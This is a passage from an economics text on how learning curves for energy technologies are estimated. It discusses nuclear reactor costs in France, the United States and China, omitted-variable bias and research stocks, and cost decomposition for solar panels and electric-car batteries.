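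Escobar Rangel and Lévêque then tried to explain the increase. The audit office reported costs for pairs of reactors, which left 29 observations. Reactor size and the number of reactors EDF had already built had a correlation of 0.87, and both rose with construction time. In an ordinary regression, these correlations made the margin of error on total experience nearly ten times wider than it would have been if the variables were unrelated. None of the seven explanatory variables had a statistically significant effect.

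They therefore used principal component regression. This method replaces the original variables with combinations of them and drops the combinations that vary least. This makes the estimates more precise, assuming that the dropped combinations hardly affect cost. Neither larger reactors nor EDF's total experience lowered cost, but experience with reactors of the same type did.

Reactors with better safety records cost more. The records cover unplanned shutdowns and lost output over each reactor's working life, so they measure how well it ran, not which rules applied when EDF built it. The result suggests that safety raises costs, which is some evidence against Grubler's view, but it doesn't show by how much.

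### Comparing firms and countries

Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel combined the French and American data because American reactors varied far more in design and builder. They divided a country's earlier reactors into four groups by whether they shared the new reactor's design, its architect-engineer, both or neither. Only experience with reactors that shared both lowered cost.

They also had to separate the effect of construction time on cost from the reverse effect, because a utility can pay more to finish sooner. They used expected growth in electricity demand to predict construction time, reasoning that future demand makes a utility hurry but doesn't change what concrete and labour cost today. That assumption could fail if many utilities hurry at once and contractors raise their prices. With this correction, longer construction raised cost substantially, and building fewer different designs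 at once shortened construction.

A larger stock of nuclear patents raised cost, whereas researchers usually find that patents lower the cost of energy technologies. Berthélemy and Escobar Rangel think this is because nuclear research has mostly aimed at safety. If so, a research variable in a nuclear cost regression partly measures regulation.

Critics of negative learning argue that France and the United States are a poor sample. The Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered* calls the idea that people get worse at a technical task the more they do it an extraordinary claim. Ted Nordhaus, a founder of the institute (not the economist William Nordhaus), made the statistical case with Lovering and Yip in *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), using overnight costs for 349 reactors in seven countries, 58% of all those built worldwide. Costs rose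 much more slowly in most of the other countries than in the United States, and they fell in South Korea. The three concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive.

Koomey, Hultman and Grubler objected that overnight cost leaves out interest, which grows when construction takes longer, and questioned whether the South Korean figures were reliable. Lovering and her co-authors defended overnight cost as the fairer basis for comparing countries and decades. The objection about interest has some merit for measuring regulation, because delaying a half-built plant is one of the main ways a new rule can add cost, but interest rates would only add noise to a measure of what builders learned. If the South Korean figures are roughly right, the international data refute the idea that reactor costs must rise with experience.

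China is the most recent counterexample. In *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?*, Liu, He and colleagues (2025) compiled construction costs from public sources for China, which had 58 reactors in operation in 2024. Cost per kilowatt halved by the early 2000s and has stayed roughly level since. They attribute this mainly to replacing imported components with domestic ones, some of which cost half as much, but also to stable regulation and a steady flow of orders. Chinese reactors usually take five or six years to build, about half as long as in France or the United States.

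Plants with a larger share of domestic components were cheaper, but this comparison does not isolate the effect of domestic production because the share rose over time along with the builders' experience. Replacing an expensive supplier with a cheap one is also a change in input prices, and it can happen only once for each component.

The level cost of Chinese reactors since the early 2000s may hide some learning. After the 2011 Fukushima accident, China sped up its adoption of more advanced safety features, but cost per kilowatt hardly changed. If the new features made reactors more expensive, something else must have made them cheaper by about the same amount. Liu and colleagues don't estimate what the safety features cost, so the size of that saving is unknown.

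### Rules that respond to experience

Some rules exist because operating more plants revealed hazards that nobody had foreseen, yet all these methods treat rules as an outside influence on cost. The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, for example, led to stricter American rules. Grubler discusses a hypothesis, named after Bupp, Derian, Komanoff and Taylor, that this is normal for a complex technology. Under this hypothesis, problems come to light as the number of plants grows, and the system around the plants becomes more complicated and expensive.

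Suppose each doubling of output lowers cost by 15% under unchanged rules, but also reveals hazards, and the new rules to address them raise cost by 8%. Cost then falls by about 8% per doubling (0.85 × 1.08 ≈ 0.92). An analyst who controls perfectly for the rules will find 15%, which is a fair measure of what the builders learned. The net 8% fall is the better figure for forecasting the effect of building more plants, because the extra plants will bring extra rules.

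Rules also respond to politics, public opinion and accidents abroad. An analyst can treat rules prompted by Fukushima as external when studying China's nuclear programme, but not when studying nuclear power worldwide.

### Designs that reset experience

When builders change the design, some of what they know no longer applies. Suppose cost falls 10% with each doubling of the number of units of one design. The eighteenth unit costs 36% less than the first. If the builder then switches to a new design whose first unit costs as much as the old design's first, cost rises 55%. A single curve through both designs would show a sharp reversal, although the builder learned at the same rate throughout.

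The French programme had six series, with 6, 18, 10, 8, 12 and 4 reactors, so EDF was often near the start of a new learning curve. Analysts can allow for this by counting experience separately for each design, as Escobar Rangel and Lévêque did, but most series have few reactors, and analysts have to decide how large a change makes a new design. The three French 900-megawatt types, for example, differ mainly in their intermediate cooling systems.

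Counting experience by design can also make other savings look like learning. The first reactor of a series has one-time engineering costs that later units don't. Even if the units differed in no other way, cost would still fall with experience of the same design. Anyone ordering several identical reactors would save money, but the saving would come from spreading a fixed cost over more units, and it would end much sooner than a power law predicts. An analyst can check for this by dropping the first unit of each series and seeing whether cost keeps falling among the rest.

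Samadi notes that some studies of power technologies instead fit separate learning rates to different periods. Grubler's French curve has such a break in 1983, at about 30 gigawatts, after which cost rose faster. Adding a break almost always improves the fit, so a break is informative when it matches a documented change in design, but not when an analyst chooses it for the better fit.

Construction cost can also fail to reflect a new design's problems. In the late 1960s, about 30% of new American fossil-fuel units had supercritical boilers, which run at very high pressure. By 1977 the share had fallen to 13%. Joskow and Rose conclude that utilities probably gave up the design because it performed poorly in operation and demand forecasts had fallen, rather than because it was expensive to build at large scale.

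After the N4, France's next reactor design was the EPR, which EDF began building at Flamanville in 2007. EDF expected it to cost about €2,000 per kilowatt, but by the end of 2012 its estimate had risen to €5,100, more than twice the cost of the N4 reactors at Chooz. The design was new, safety expectations were higher, and French builders had not completed a reactor for several years. Because France has only one reactor of this design, a regression cannot separate the effects of these three causes.

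## Estimating learning, research and time trends together

After correcting a cost series for input prices, plant size and regulation, an analyst still has to account for other possible causes that rose along with cumulative output, usually including research spending and the supply of ideas from other industries. The common approach is to put every suspected cause into one regression, which divides the fall in cost among them. This works well only if the causes moved differently from one another and none of them is itself a result of experience.

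### What a missing cause does to the estimate

Suppose cost depends on cumulative output and on one other cause, x:

log c = constant − b·log Y − ρ·x

Here ρ is the fall in log cost when x rises by one unit. An analyst who leaves x out gets the slope

β = b + ρ·δ

where δ is the average rise in x for each unit rise in log Y. This is the omitted-variable formula. The error depends on how strongly x affects cost and on how closely x follows cumulative output. A powerful cause that moves independently of output (δ = 0) makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. If x is calendar time, then ρ is h, each unit of log Y takes 1/g years, and the formula becomes Nordhaus's β = b + h/g.

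Suppose x is the logarithm of a stock of research, with b = 0.20 and ρ = 0.15. If the stock grows 0.8% for every 1% growth in cumulative output, the estimated slope is 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.32. The analyst then reports a learning rate of 20%, although the true rate is 13%.

Every additional missing cause adds its own ρ·δ, and some of these are negative. Suppose new safety rules in the same industry contribute −0.10. With research and rules both missing, the slope is 0.22, which happens to be close to the true 0.20. If the rules follow output and not research, adding research but not the rules would lower the slope to about 0.10, so including a legitimate control would make the estimate worse.

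The formula is also useful when there are no data on the missing cause. For half of a slope of 0.30 to be spurious, the missing cause must contribute 0.15. If the cause grows half as fast as cumulative output, its ρ must be 0.30, which means that doubling the cause would cut cost by 19%. The analyst can then judge whether any known cause is that strong.

### Adding a stock of research

Energy researchers usually add research through a two-factor learning curve. In the form that Odam and de Vries set out, converted to the notation used here, it is

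c = c0 · Y^(−b) · R^(−ρ)

R is the stock of useful research. Each year part of it becomes obsolete and new spending adds to it:

R(t) = (1 − λ)·R(t − 1) + E(t − n)

Here E is research spending, n is the number of years before spending affects production, and λ is the share of the stock that becomes obsolete each year. If the stock is 100, λ is 5% and 12 units of past spending mature this year, the new stock is 107. With ρ = 0.15, cost falls 1%. The learning-by-searching rate is the percentage fall in cost each time R doubles. It equals 1 − 2^(−ρ), or about 10% in this example.

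If research stops, the equation implies that the stock shrinks 5% a year and cost rises 0.8% a year, even though nobody at the factory has forgotten anything. Old research may become less useful for making further improvements, but that seldom makes production more expensive.

Estimating a two-factor curve requires uneven research spending, just as estimating a time trend requires uneven output. If spending grows steadily, the research stock R eventually grows at the same rate, so its logarithm is a straight line over time, as is the logarithm of Y when output grows steadily. A sudden budget cut or crash programme is therefore more informative than decades of smooth growth. Short series also rarely contain enough information to estimate n and λ, so analysts often have to assume them, and they have to guess the starting stock of research.

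Many studies measure research by public spending because governments publish those figures. This leaves out company spending, which may affect cost differently. Odam and de Vries therefore built a second stock from wind power patents. They counted only inventions whose owners also sought protection in another country, because companies seldom pay for that unless they think a patent is valuable. The patent classes they used cover the turbine but not its assembly and installation at the site, although Odam and de Vries cite the International Energy Agency's view that wind learning curves should include savings from better site selection and maintenance.

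The patent stock and the public spending stock gave consistent learning estimates. This is mildly reassuring because it suggests that the result doesn't depend on the flaws of one measure. But two stocks that rise over the same years would tend to give similar estimates even if neither measured the research that lowered costs.

### Levels or yearly changes

The two-factor curve relates the level of cost to the levels of output and research. An analyst can instead relate their yearly changes:

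change in log c = −h − b·(change in log Y) − ρ·(change in log R)

The constant in this equation is the time trend. An analyst who fits yearly changes without a constant therefore assumes that h is zero.

The choice between a regression in levels and one in yearly changes depends mainly on how long the errors last, meaning whether a cost above the fitted line this year tends to stay above it next year. When the correlation between successive errors is 0.5, thirty years of trending data contain about as much information as ten independent observations. An analyst can then keep the regression in levels and widen the margins of error accordingly. When the correlation is close to 1, cost is nearly a random walk, and yearly changes are safer because a good fit in levels may be accidental.

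Odam and de Vries tested wind investment costs and cumulative capacity for random walks. They could not reject a random walk in either series, and conclude that learning curves estimated from such data may be spurious. Their evidence is thin, with 44 yearly observations in total and only ten to fourteen per country. It justifies caution about wind learning rates but doesn't show that they are wrong.

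Using yearly changes discards the long-run relationship between cost and experience, which may be the most informative part of the data. Errors in measuring cost also matter more, because the true change in a year is small. And if engineers need two years to turn a lesson into a cheaper product, a regression on same-year changes will miss most of the learning. Changes over three or five years are a reasonable compromise when the series is long enough. If regressions on levels and on changes give very different values of b, neither estimate deserves much trust until the analyst knows why.

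### Checks on the result

An analyst should run these checks in order, because a failure early on often explains the later ones.

1. Measure how closely the explanatory variables move together. Regress log Y on all the others and note the share of its variation they account for, S. The margin of error on b is wider by a factor of 1/√(1 − S) than it would be if the variables were unrelated, which is about 3 at S = 0.9 and 10 at S = 0.99. Comparing variables two at a time can miss the problem, since Y may closely follow a combination of the others.
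2. Estimate the equation with and without a time trend. If b barely changes, steady outside progress is an unlikely explanation for it. If b collapses, look at its margin of error. A small b with a narrow margin is evidence against learning, but a small b with a wide margin is evidence of very little.
3. Check the signs and sizes of all the coefficients, including those of no direct interest. More research should not raise cost, and the coefficient on an input's price should be close to that input's share of cost. A wrong sign often means that a variable is standing in for something else. Nordhaus's learning rate of 77% for American business is the same kind of warning.
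4. Re-estimate the equation on different periods, dropping the first few years and then the last few. If the learning rate changes a lot, the full-period figure is an average of different regimes or the product of a few unusual years.

### Time trends in wind and solar power

Papineau (2006), in *An economic perspective on experience curves and dynamic economies*, and Söderholm and Sundqvist (2007), in *Empirical challenges in the use of learning curves*, found that the experience coefficient for renewable energy often fell sharply when they added a time trend. Söderholm and Sundqvist used wind power data from four western European countries, and their estimated learning rates differed significantly with the equation and the estimation method. The reasons they give include omitted causes, reverse causality and doubts about how well the available data represent learning-by-doing.

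In *Wind power learning rates*, Lindman and Söderholm (2012) gathered 113 estimates of the learning rate for wind power and studied how the choice of equation and data affected them. Odam and de Vries point out that some of the estimates are negative and the highest exceed 30%. Many of the studies cover the same industry in overlapping years, so differences in how well people learned to build turbines can't explain a range that wide.

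A sharp fall in the experience coefficient when a time trend is added does not show why it fell. Turbine makers sell across borders, so a wind farm in Spain benefits from what a manufacturer learned in Denmark or Germany. If the analyst measures experience by Spain's own capacity, the time trend absorbs the world industry's learning because it arrives steadily from abroad. The experience coefficient then covers only local learning, such as how to choose sites and install turbines.

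### Solar manufacturers from 2005 to 2012

Pillai ran regressions of this kind on 99 yearly observations of unit cost from solar companies' accounts, first relating cost to time, cumulative industry output and plant size one at a time, and then including all three with several other causes. The table gives the change in log cost for a one-unit rise in the log of each variable, or for one more year, with the standard error after the ± sign.

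| Variable | On its own | With all the others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cumulative industry output | −0.30 ± 0.02 | +0.36 ± 0.26 |
| Time | −0.21 ± 0.01 | −0.25 ± 0.18 |
| Plant size | −0.35 ± 0.03 | −0.02 ± 0.03 |
| Silicon price | | +0.77 ± 0.13 |
| Silicon used per watt | | +0.51 ± 0.10 |
| Panel efficiency | | −0.87 ± 0.40 |
| Industry investment that year | | −0.27 ± 0.07 |

The full equation also allows for lower costs at Chinese companies and for each company's efficiency at the start.

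When cumulative output is the only explanatory variable, the estimated learning rate is 19%. With the other variables included, the estimate is that cost rises 28% with each doubling of cumulative output, but the standard error is thirteen times as large. The 95% confidence interval runs from a large increase to a fall of about 10% per doubling, so if the rest of the equation is right, the data are compatible with modest learning but not with a rate of 19%. The estimate for plant size is more precise. Its standard error hardly changed, and its 95% confidence interval allows a saving of at most about 5% with each doubling of plant size.

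Pillai notes that Nemet found plant size to be the main source of savings between 1975 and 2001. Both results may be correct. Plants were small in Nemet's period, when building larger ones probably saved more. By 2012, the average plant in Pillai's data had a capacity of over 1,000 megawatts.

*Source of Cost Reduction in Solar Photovoltaics* (Pillai and Cruz, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, explains why the simple learning curve looked convincing. When the silicon shortage ended after 2008, the price of silicon fell while panel production was booming, with much of the growth coming from low-cost Chinese companies. The learning curve for these years is nearly flat until 2008 and steep afterwards, so it would fail a check of stability across periods.

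The coefficient on the silicon price is also suspect. When Pillai keeps only the significant variables, it is 0.91, so a 10% fall in the silicon price goes with a 9% fall in the cost of a panel. But even when the silicon price peaked at about $120 per kilogram in Pillai and Cruz's price series, silicon made up at most a quarter of the cost of a panel. The production model behind the regression also requires the price of silicon and the amount used to have the same coefficient, since a company's spending on silicon is the product of the two, but the estimates are 0.91 and 0.52. The coefficient on the silicon price probably reflects something else that changed for all the companies at once, such as the prices of other materials.

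The sample is also smaller than it looks. Cumulative industry output, the silicon price, industry investment and time are the same for every company in a given year, so eight years of data give only eight values of each, which is few for separating the effects of four variables. Pillai also tried each company's own cumulative output, which differs between companies, and got similar results. This makes it less likely that a company's own production experience had a large effect of the kind the equation can detect.

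### Controls that experience itself causes

Silicon use is a doubtful control for another reason. Panel makers reduced it by making solar cells thinner and losing less material in manufacturing, and people can learn to do both by making panels. With silicon use and efficiency in the equation, the coefficient on cumulative output measures whether experience makes panels cheaper when they contain the same amount of silicon and convert the same share of light, so it leaves out learning that cut costs by saving silicon.

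The omitted-variable formula gives the change in slope when research is left out, but whether that change is an error depends on what paid for the research. In the research example, leaving out the research stock raised the slope from 0.20 to 0.32. If public budgets paid for all the research, the extra 0.12 is an error. If growing sales paid for all of it, the extra 0.12 is a real effect of demand. If sales paid for half, extra demand lowers cost with an exponent of 0.26, or 16.5% per doubling. In that case, the regression with research understates the effect of demand at 13%, and the regression without it overstates the effect at 20%.

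Controls like these can also bias the estimate of the remaining learning effect. Suppose two companies use equally little silicon per watt, but one has made ten times as many panels. The less experienced company must have had some other advantage to match it, perhaps better engineers, who probably lower its other costs too. Among companies with the same silicon use, experience then appears to have no effect on costs or even to raise them. This may partly explain the positive coefficient in Pillai's full equation.

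Pillai attributes 7.0 percentage points of the 20.9% annual fall in unit cost to cheaper silicon, 5.3 to industry investment, 5.0 to lower silicon use and 2.1 to higher efficiency, leaving 1.5 unexplained. Extra demand for panels could have contributed to the changes in investment, silicon use and efficiency, which together account for 12.4 points, or 59% of the decline. Pillai concludes that policy should target technology in the panel industry and among its suppliers. But the lack of a significant learning effect in these regressions doesn't show that subsidies for buying panels failed to lower costs.

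Pillai and Cruz report that Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000) studied a large chemical company whose cost reductions appeared to come from learning, and traced them to the company's research and related activities. Production experience by itself therefore accounts for less of the savings than it first appeared to. But if the company did the research because it expected sales, demand still drove the savings.

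Controls don't always weaken the learning effect. Pillai and Cruz also cite four studies in which other variables only added to the effect of learning or had no effect.

An analyst therefore has to choose controls that fit the question. To measure the full effect of extra demand, the equation should include causes from outside the industry, such as public research, regulation and the prices of widely traded inputs, and leave out plant size, material use and research funded by sales. To isolate learning-by-doing, it should also include plant size and research. Some variables, such as the silicon price, reflect both outside causes and the industry's own demand. Reporting the estimate both with and without them is more honest than reporting only one.

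### Electric-car batteries

The effects of experience and time are easier to separate when companies have different amounts of experience in the same year. *Drive Down the Cost* (Barwick, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) uses such differences among makers of electric-car batteries. Its data cover car sales from 2013 to 2020 in 13 countries, which together made up over 95% of the world market, and include each model's battery supplier.

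Battery costs are commercial secrets, so they had to infer them. They started with the price of each car and subtracted the carmaker's markup, which they calculated from how strongly buyers respond to price. They then subtracted the battery supplier's markup, using a model of bargaining between supplier and carmaker, and the cost of the rest of the car, based on features such as size and horsepower. What remains is the cost of the battery. Per kilowatt-hour, they assume that it follows

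cost = c0 · Y^(−b) + chemistry + plant capacity + time trend

Y is the supplier's own past output, measured in cars. The terms are added rather than multiplied, so the learning rate strictly applies only to the experience term, not to the whole cost.

| Controls (January 2025 version) | b | Learning rate | Time trend, per kWh per year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car features and differences between countries, brands, suppliers and years | 0.203 | 13% | |
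| The same, with a time trend in battery cost | 0.135 | 9% | −$24 |
| Full set, including plant capacity and carmakers' assembly experience | 0.113 | 7.5% | −$32 |

The time trend and the other controls nearly halve the coefficient. The first equation already contains many controls, so even the 13% does not come from a simple experience curve. Industry studies with aggregate data report 20–28%, but they often allow too little for outside progress. Part of the gap may also come from measuring experience by company, since one supplier's output can double more often than the whole industry's.

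To guard against reverse causality, Barwick and colleagues replaced each supplier's actual experience with the experience they would have predicted from government policy. One model predicts which supplier each car would use, based on characteristics from the first year of the data, carmakers' preference for domestic suppliers, and China's "whitelist". From January 2016 to June 2019, the whitelist limited Chinese subsidies to cars with batteries from approved producers, all of them Chinese. A second model predicts how many cars would sell, given their features and the subsidies in each country. Barwick and colleagues multiplied the two predictions and added up past years to get each supplier's predicted experience. A supplier whose customers sold cars in a country with generous subsidies gained experience for reasons unrelated to its own costs. If its costs then fell faster than those of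 other suppliers, learning is the likely reason.

This requires subsidies and the whitelist to be unrelated to other changes in cost. Barwick and colleagues point out that Chinese subsidies jumped at particular driving ranges, where there is no reason to expect costs to jump. The assumption is harder to defend for the whitelist, because a government that protects its battery makers may also give them cheap land or loans, which would lower their costs for reasons other than experience.

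The result depends much less on the bargaining model. It stayed similar under different assumptions about the suppliers' bargaining power. In versions of the model where suppliers could cut prices now to learn faster, the learning rate ranged from 6.6% to 8.0%.

The estimate has changed between versions. It was 8.6% in the abstract of a November 2024 seminar, EPIC's *Hyuk-soo Kwon, University of Chicago* (2024); 7.5% in the January 2025 version; and 9.2% in the abstract of the later revision by Barwick and colleagues. In the January version, learning accounts for 35.5% of the cost decline and industry-wide technical progress for 39.9%. In the revised paper, learning accounts for 42% and technical progress for 34%, according to SCCEI's *It’s Not Just Subsidies*, a Stanford research brief. Because the ranking of the two causes changed, it is safer to say that they were of similar importance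 than to say which was larger.

The share attributed to technical progress is the coefficient on a time trend, which may also contain learning. Barwick and colleagues tried to measure learning from the experience of the whole world industry, but that experience was so highly correlated with the trend that they could not estimate its effect reliably. They did estimate learning between rivals in the same country, and found that a supplier learned only 4.4% as much from a battery made by a rival as from one of its own. That estimate is imprecise and does not cover knowledge that crosses borders. The trend includes whatever all suppliers learned from one another worldwide.

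The time trend may also include the effects of research. When Barwick and colleagues added each supplier's cumulative patents, suppliers with more patents had lower costs, and the time trend no longer reduced cost. The learning coefficient stayed about the same but became much less precise. They later described their results as robust to controlling for companies' innovation, which is generous given the imprecise estimate. To correct for reverse causality in patents, they used the subsidies each supplier had received, which are also the main source of variation in its predicted experience. Because the same policy drove both sales and patents, it is much clearer that subsidised demand lowered battery costs than whether the savings came from production experience or research.

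## Breaking cost down into engineering parts

Pillai's regressions used only eight years of data to separate the effects of variables that rose and fell together. Engineers can calculate some of these effects without a regression. If a solar panel converts twice as much light into electricity and costs the same to make, its cost per watt halves, whatever else changed in those years.

In cost decomposition, the analyst writes an equation for unit cost in terms of physical quantities and prices, enters values for two dates, and calculates how much each variable contributed to the change. The size of each effect comes from the equation, so collinearity is not a problem. But the equation doesn't show how far learning, research or demand caused the change in each variable, so the analyst must decide that separately.

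### A cost equation for solar panels

Kavlak, McNerney and Trancik (2018), in *Evaluating the causes of cost reduction in photovoltaic modules*, applied the method to silicon panels, using data for 1980, 2001 and 2012. A typical panel contains 72 wafers, thin slices of silicon that manufacturers turn into solar cells. In simplified form, their equation for the cost per watt is

c = (silicon + other materials + factory costs) / (watts per wafer × yield)

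The three costs in brackets are in dollars per wafer, and yield is the share of production that passes inspection. The silicon cost is the weight of silicon needed for a wafer times its price. The cost of other materials, such as glass and metal pastes, is proportional to wafer area. Factory costs cover labour, electricity, maintenance and equipment. They are proportional to K^(−0.27), where K is the number of panels a plant can make in a year, so they fall as plants get larger.

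In 1980 a wafer had an area of 90 square centimetres and an efficiency of 8%, which gave about 0.8 watts. The finished wafer weighed about 10 grams, but manufacturers lost 80% of the silicon they used, so each wafer needed 52 grams, which cost $6.60 at $126 per kilogram. With a yield of 75%, the silicon cost 6.60 / (0.8 × 0.75), or about $11 per watt, close to the published figure of $10.88.

### Dividing a saving between variables

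When two variables change together, the saving attributed to each depends on which one the analyst changes first. Suppose a product needs 10 units of an input at a price of 5, and later needs 5 units at a price of 1. The cost of the input falls from 50 to 5. If the quantity changes first, it saves 25 and the lower price saves another 20. If the price changes first, it saves 40 and the lower quantity saves only 5.

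Kavlak and colleagues avoid this choice by giving each part of the cost a representative value for the whole period:

representative value = (change in cost) / (change in the logarithm of cost)

In the example, the representative value is 45 / ln(10), or 19.5. Each variable's contribution is this value times the change in the variable's logarithm. The lower quantity therefore saves 19.5 × ln(2) = 13.5, and the lower price saves 19.5 × ln(5) = 31.5. Together they account for the full 45.

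The result is exact if every variable changes at a constant percentage rate throughout the period. If one variable improves early, while the product is still expensive, it lowers cost by more than the formula attributes to it.

These are the costs of solar panels in 2015 dollars per watt, with the representative values for the first period:

| | 1980 | 2001 | 2012 | Representative value, 1980–2001 |
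| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silicon | 10.88 | 0.56 | 0.14 | 3.48 |
| Other materials | 9.17 | 1.19 | 0.56 | 3.91 |
| Factory costs | 9.01 | 2.33 | 0.38 | 4.94 |
| Total | 29.07 | 4.08 | 1.08 | |

Average panel efficiency rose from 8% to 13% between 1980 and 2001. Since a more efficient panel spreads all three costs over more watts, the saving is

(3.48 + 3.91 + 4.94) × ln(13/8) ≈ 5.98

The published figure is $5.96 per watt, and the small difference probably comes from rounding. Efficiency therefore accounts for 24% of the total $24.99 decline.

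### What made panels cheaper

| Variable | Change, 1980 to 2012 | Share of decline, 1980–2001 | Share, 2001–2012 | Share, 1980–2012 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Efficiency | 8% to 15.2% | 24% | 12% | 23% |
| Cost of other materials per unit area | | 22% | 14% | 21% |
| Silicon price | $126 to $26 per kg | 18% | 3% | 16% |
| Silicon use per unit area | down 84% | 15% | 8% | 14% |
| Wafer area | 90 to 243 cm² | 11% | 16% | 11% |
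| Plant size | 1 to 1,000 MW a year | 8% | 36% | 11% |
| Yield | 75% to 95% | 7% | 7% | 7% |
| Factory costs at a fixed plant size | | −5% | 4% | −4% |

No single variable accounts for a quarter of the total decline in solar panel costs. Kavlak and colleagues think this may explain why the decline was so steady, since progress in one variable could make up for a pause in another. Plant size mattered little before 2001 but was the largest contributor afterwards.

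The last column mostly describes the years before 2001, because 89% of the dollar savings came while panels were still expensive. An experience curve depends on percentage changes instead, and cost fell 86% in the first period and 74% in the second. Weighting each period by its percentage decline raises the contribution of plant size over the 32 years from 11% to about 19% and lowers that of efficiency from 23% to 19%.

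The breakdown also relies on only three dates to cover 32 years. Without the 2001 figures, the same formula gives efficiency 19% of the dollar savings and plant size 14%. The breakdown leaves out events between the dates. The silicon shortage began and ended between 2001 and 2012, so the price of silicon accounts for only 3% of the decline over that period, whereas Pillai, whose data begin in 2005, attributed a third of the decline he studied to silicon prices.

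The data for 1980 are particularly uncertain. Kavlak and colleagues averaged three estimates of the silicon price, $66, $150 and $162 per kilogram. If total material costs were the same, cheaper silicon explains about 5% of the cost decline to 2001 using the lowest estimate and about 25% using the highest. They also averaged two estimates of total cost in 1980, $22 and $36 per watt.

The shares always add up to 100%, even if the equation is incomplete. Kavlak and colleagues calculated the cost of other materials by subtracting silicon from total material costs, and they set factory costs at a fixed plant size to match the remaining cost. An error in the total, or a cause missing from the equation, therefore shows up in one of those two variables.

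In tests that changed each variable by up to 20% in each year, efficiency and other materials sometimes traded places as the largest contributor before 2001, but both remained important. The exponent of 0.27 is the middle of a range from 0.14 to 0.41, and across that range plant size's contribution over the whole period varies from 6% to 17%.

### Why estimates for plant size differ

Gregory Nemet had already broken down the cost of solar panels year by year in *How well does Learning-by-doing Explain Cost Reductions...* (2006), which attributed 43% of the decline from 1980 to 2001 to larger plants, 30% to efficiency and 12% to cheaper silicon. Kavlak and colleagues quote his figure for plant size as 46%, while their own estimate is 8%.

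Most of the gap comes from four modelling choices. The table starts with Nemet's assumptions about plant size, applied to Kavlak and colleagues' cost data, and then replaces them one at a time.

| Assumption | Saving from larger plants ($ per watt) | Share of decline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nemet's: plants grow 112-fold, and all costs fall with an exponent of 0.18 | 10.5 | 42% |
| Only factory costs fall with plant size | 4.2 | 17% |
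| The typical plant in 1980 made 1 MW a year, not 0.125 MW | 2.3 | 9% |
| Plant size means panels per year, not watts | 1.4 | 6% |
| The exponent is 0.27 | 2.1 | 8% |

Excluding materials is the change with the largest effect. A larger plant does not need less glass per panel, so excluding materials makes sense for savings inside the plant. But a company that buys more glass may pay a lower price for it. Kavlak and colleagues allow for this later by counting half of the savings on other materials as economies of scale, which brings the total for scale before 2001 to 19%.

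Measuring a plant's size in panels rather than watts is also an improvement. If panels become more efficient, a plant that makes the same number of them produces more watts, so measuring its size in watts counts part of the efficiency gain twice.

The disagreement over plant size in 1980 is about facts. One of the two sources that Kavlak and colleagues cite for their 1 MW figure describes a plant that was large for the time, not a typical one. If typical plants were smaller, the 8% figure is too low.

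Nemet's method, unlike the later one, can leave part of the decline unexplained. His variables explained about 95% of the fall from 1980 to 2001 but less than half of the fall from 1975 to 1979. The market was then shifting from satellites, which made up 96% of it in 1974, to uses on the ground, which made up 64% by 1979. Satellite panels cost about 2.5 times as much per watt, partly because they had to be lighter and more reliable. Nemet calculated that this shift explains $22 of the $28 his variables left unexplained. Fitting an experience curve to those years would attribute much of the shift's effect to learning.

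An engineering model can underestimate cost declines when it omits a variable, as an earlier version of the study also shows. *Technical Change in Photovoltaics and the Applicability of the Learning Curve Model* (Nemet, 2005) used the equations to test a target of $1.00 per watt by 2050. It assumed better efficiency, thinner wafers and larger plants but no change in the price of silicon, and it left out other materials. Under those assumptions, reaching the target required 1.3 terawatts of installed panels and 45 years of growth at 11% a year. In Kavlak and colleagues' data, the average inflation-adjusted cost had reached that level by 2012. Other materials and wafer area, which had little or no role in Nemet's model, contributed 30% of the decline between 2001 and 2012.

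### From variables to causes

Higher efficiency explains why a panel costs less per watt but not why efficiency rose. Kavlak and colleagues therefore assigned each variable to the activity that they thought had improved it. They defined the activities as follows:

- Research covers improvements that needed a laboratory or a nonroutine activity, such as running an experimental production line.
- Learning-by-doing covers small improvements that came from repeating routine manufacturing.
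- Economies of scale cover savings from larger plants, bulk buying and larger suppliers.

They attributed the savings from changes in efficiency, silicon use and wafer area to research, those from plant size to economies of scale, and those from yield to learning-by-doing. They split the savings on other materials equally between research and scale. Until 2001 solar companies mostly used silicon that chip makers had rejected, so they counted its falling price as an outside cause in that period. After 2001 they counted it as an effect of scale.

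They also tried assigning other materials entirely to research or entirely to scale, and giving learning-by-doing half of the savings from silicon use and wafer area. The table shows the resulting range, along with the main result weighted by percentage declines.

| Cause | Share of dollar savings, 1980–2012 | Range under other assignments | Share weighted by percentage declines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
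| Research | 59% | 35–70% | 54% |
| Economies of scale | 22% | 12–33% | 30% |
| Learning-by-doing | 7% | 7–20% | 7% |
| Other | 12% | 12% | 9% |

These ranges reflect only different judgements about the same data. Research is the largest cause in every case, but only narrowly at the bottom of its range, where scale reaches 33%.

### Little learning-by-doing, but a large effect of demand

The share for learning-by-doing is small partly because the definition is narrow. It excludes anything a company discovered on an experimental line, even if problems in ordinary production prompted the experiment. Much of what Boeing's managers learned about organising B-17 production would not clearly qualify either, because they were changing the routine. Some of the 7% may belong in another category, since automation could have raised yield without any learning on the factory floor.

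Nemet reached a similar conclusion by a different method. He judged experience to be a strong influence only on wafer size, silicon use and yield, which together contributed 8% of the cost decline from 1980 to 2001. Universities and government laboratories, which had almost no production experience, set ten of the 16 efficiency records for laboratory cells since 1980. He also found that some companies expanded quickly with little experience. The German company Q-Cells began making solar cells in 2001 with a line of 12 megawatts a year and was making 50 megawatts two years later.

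The laboratory records are the better evidence. A new company can hire experienced staff and buy machines that suppliers improved while working with earlier customers. Nemet (2012) notes in *Solar Photovoltaics* that German demand was large enough to support toolmakers that built equipment specifically for solar manufacturers. Q-Cells' rapid growth shows that a company could expand without much experience of its own, but it doesn't show that the industry's experience was unimportant.

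Demand can have a large effect on cost even if learning-by-doing has a small share, because sales also pay for larger plants and private research. Kavlak and colleagues assumed that companies produced half of the research effect, because public and private spending on clean energy research had been roughly equal. Adding half of research's 59% share to the shares for scale and learning-by-doing gives a total of 59%, which they round to 60%. MIT News' *Explaining the plummeting cost of solar power* puts the share for government research, the other half of the research effect, at roughly 30%.

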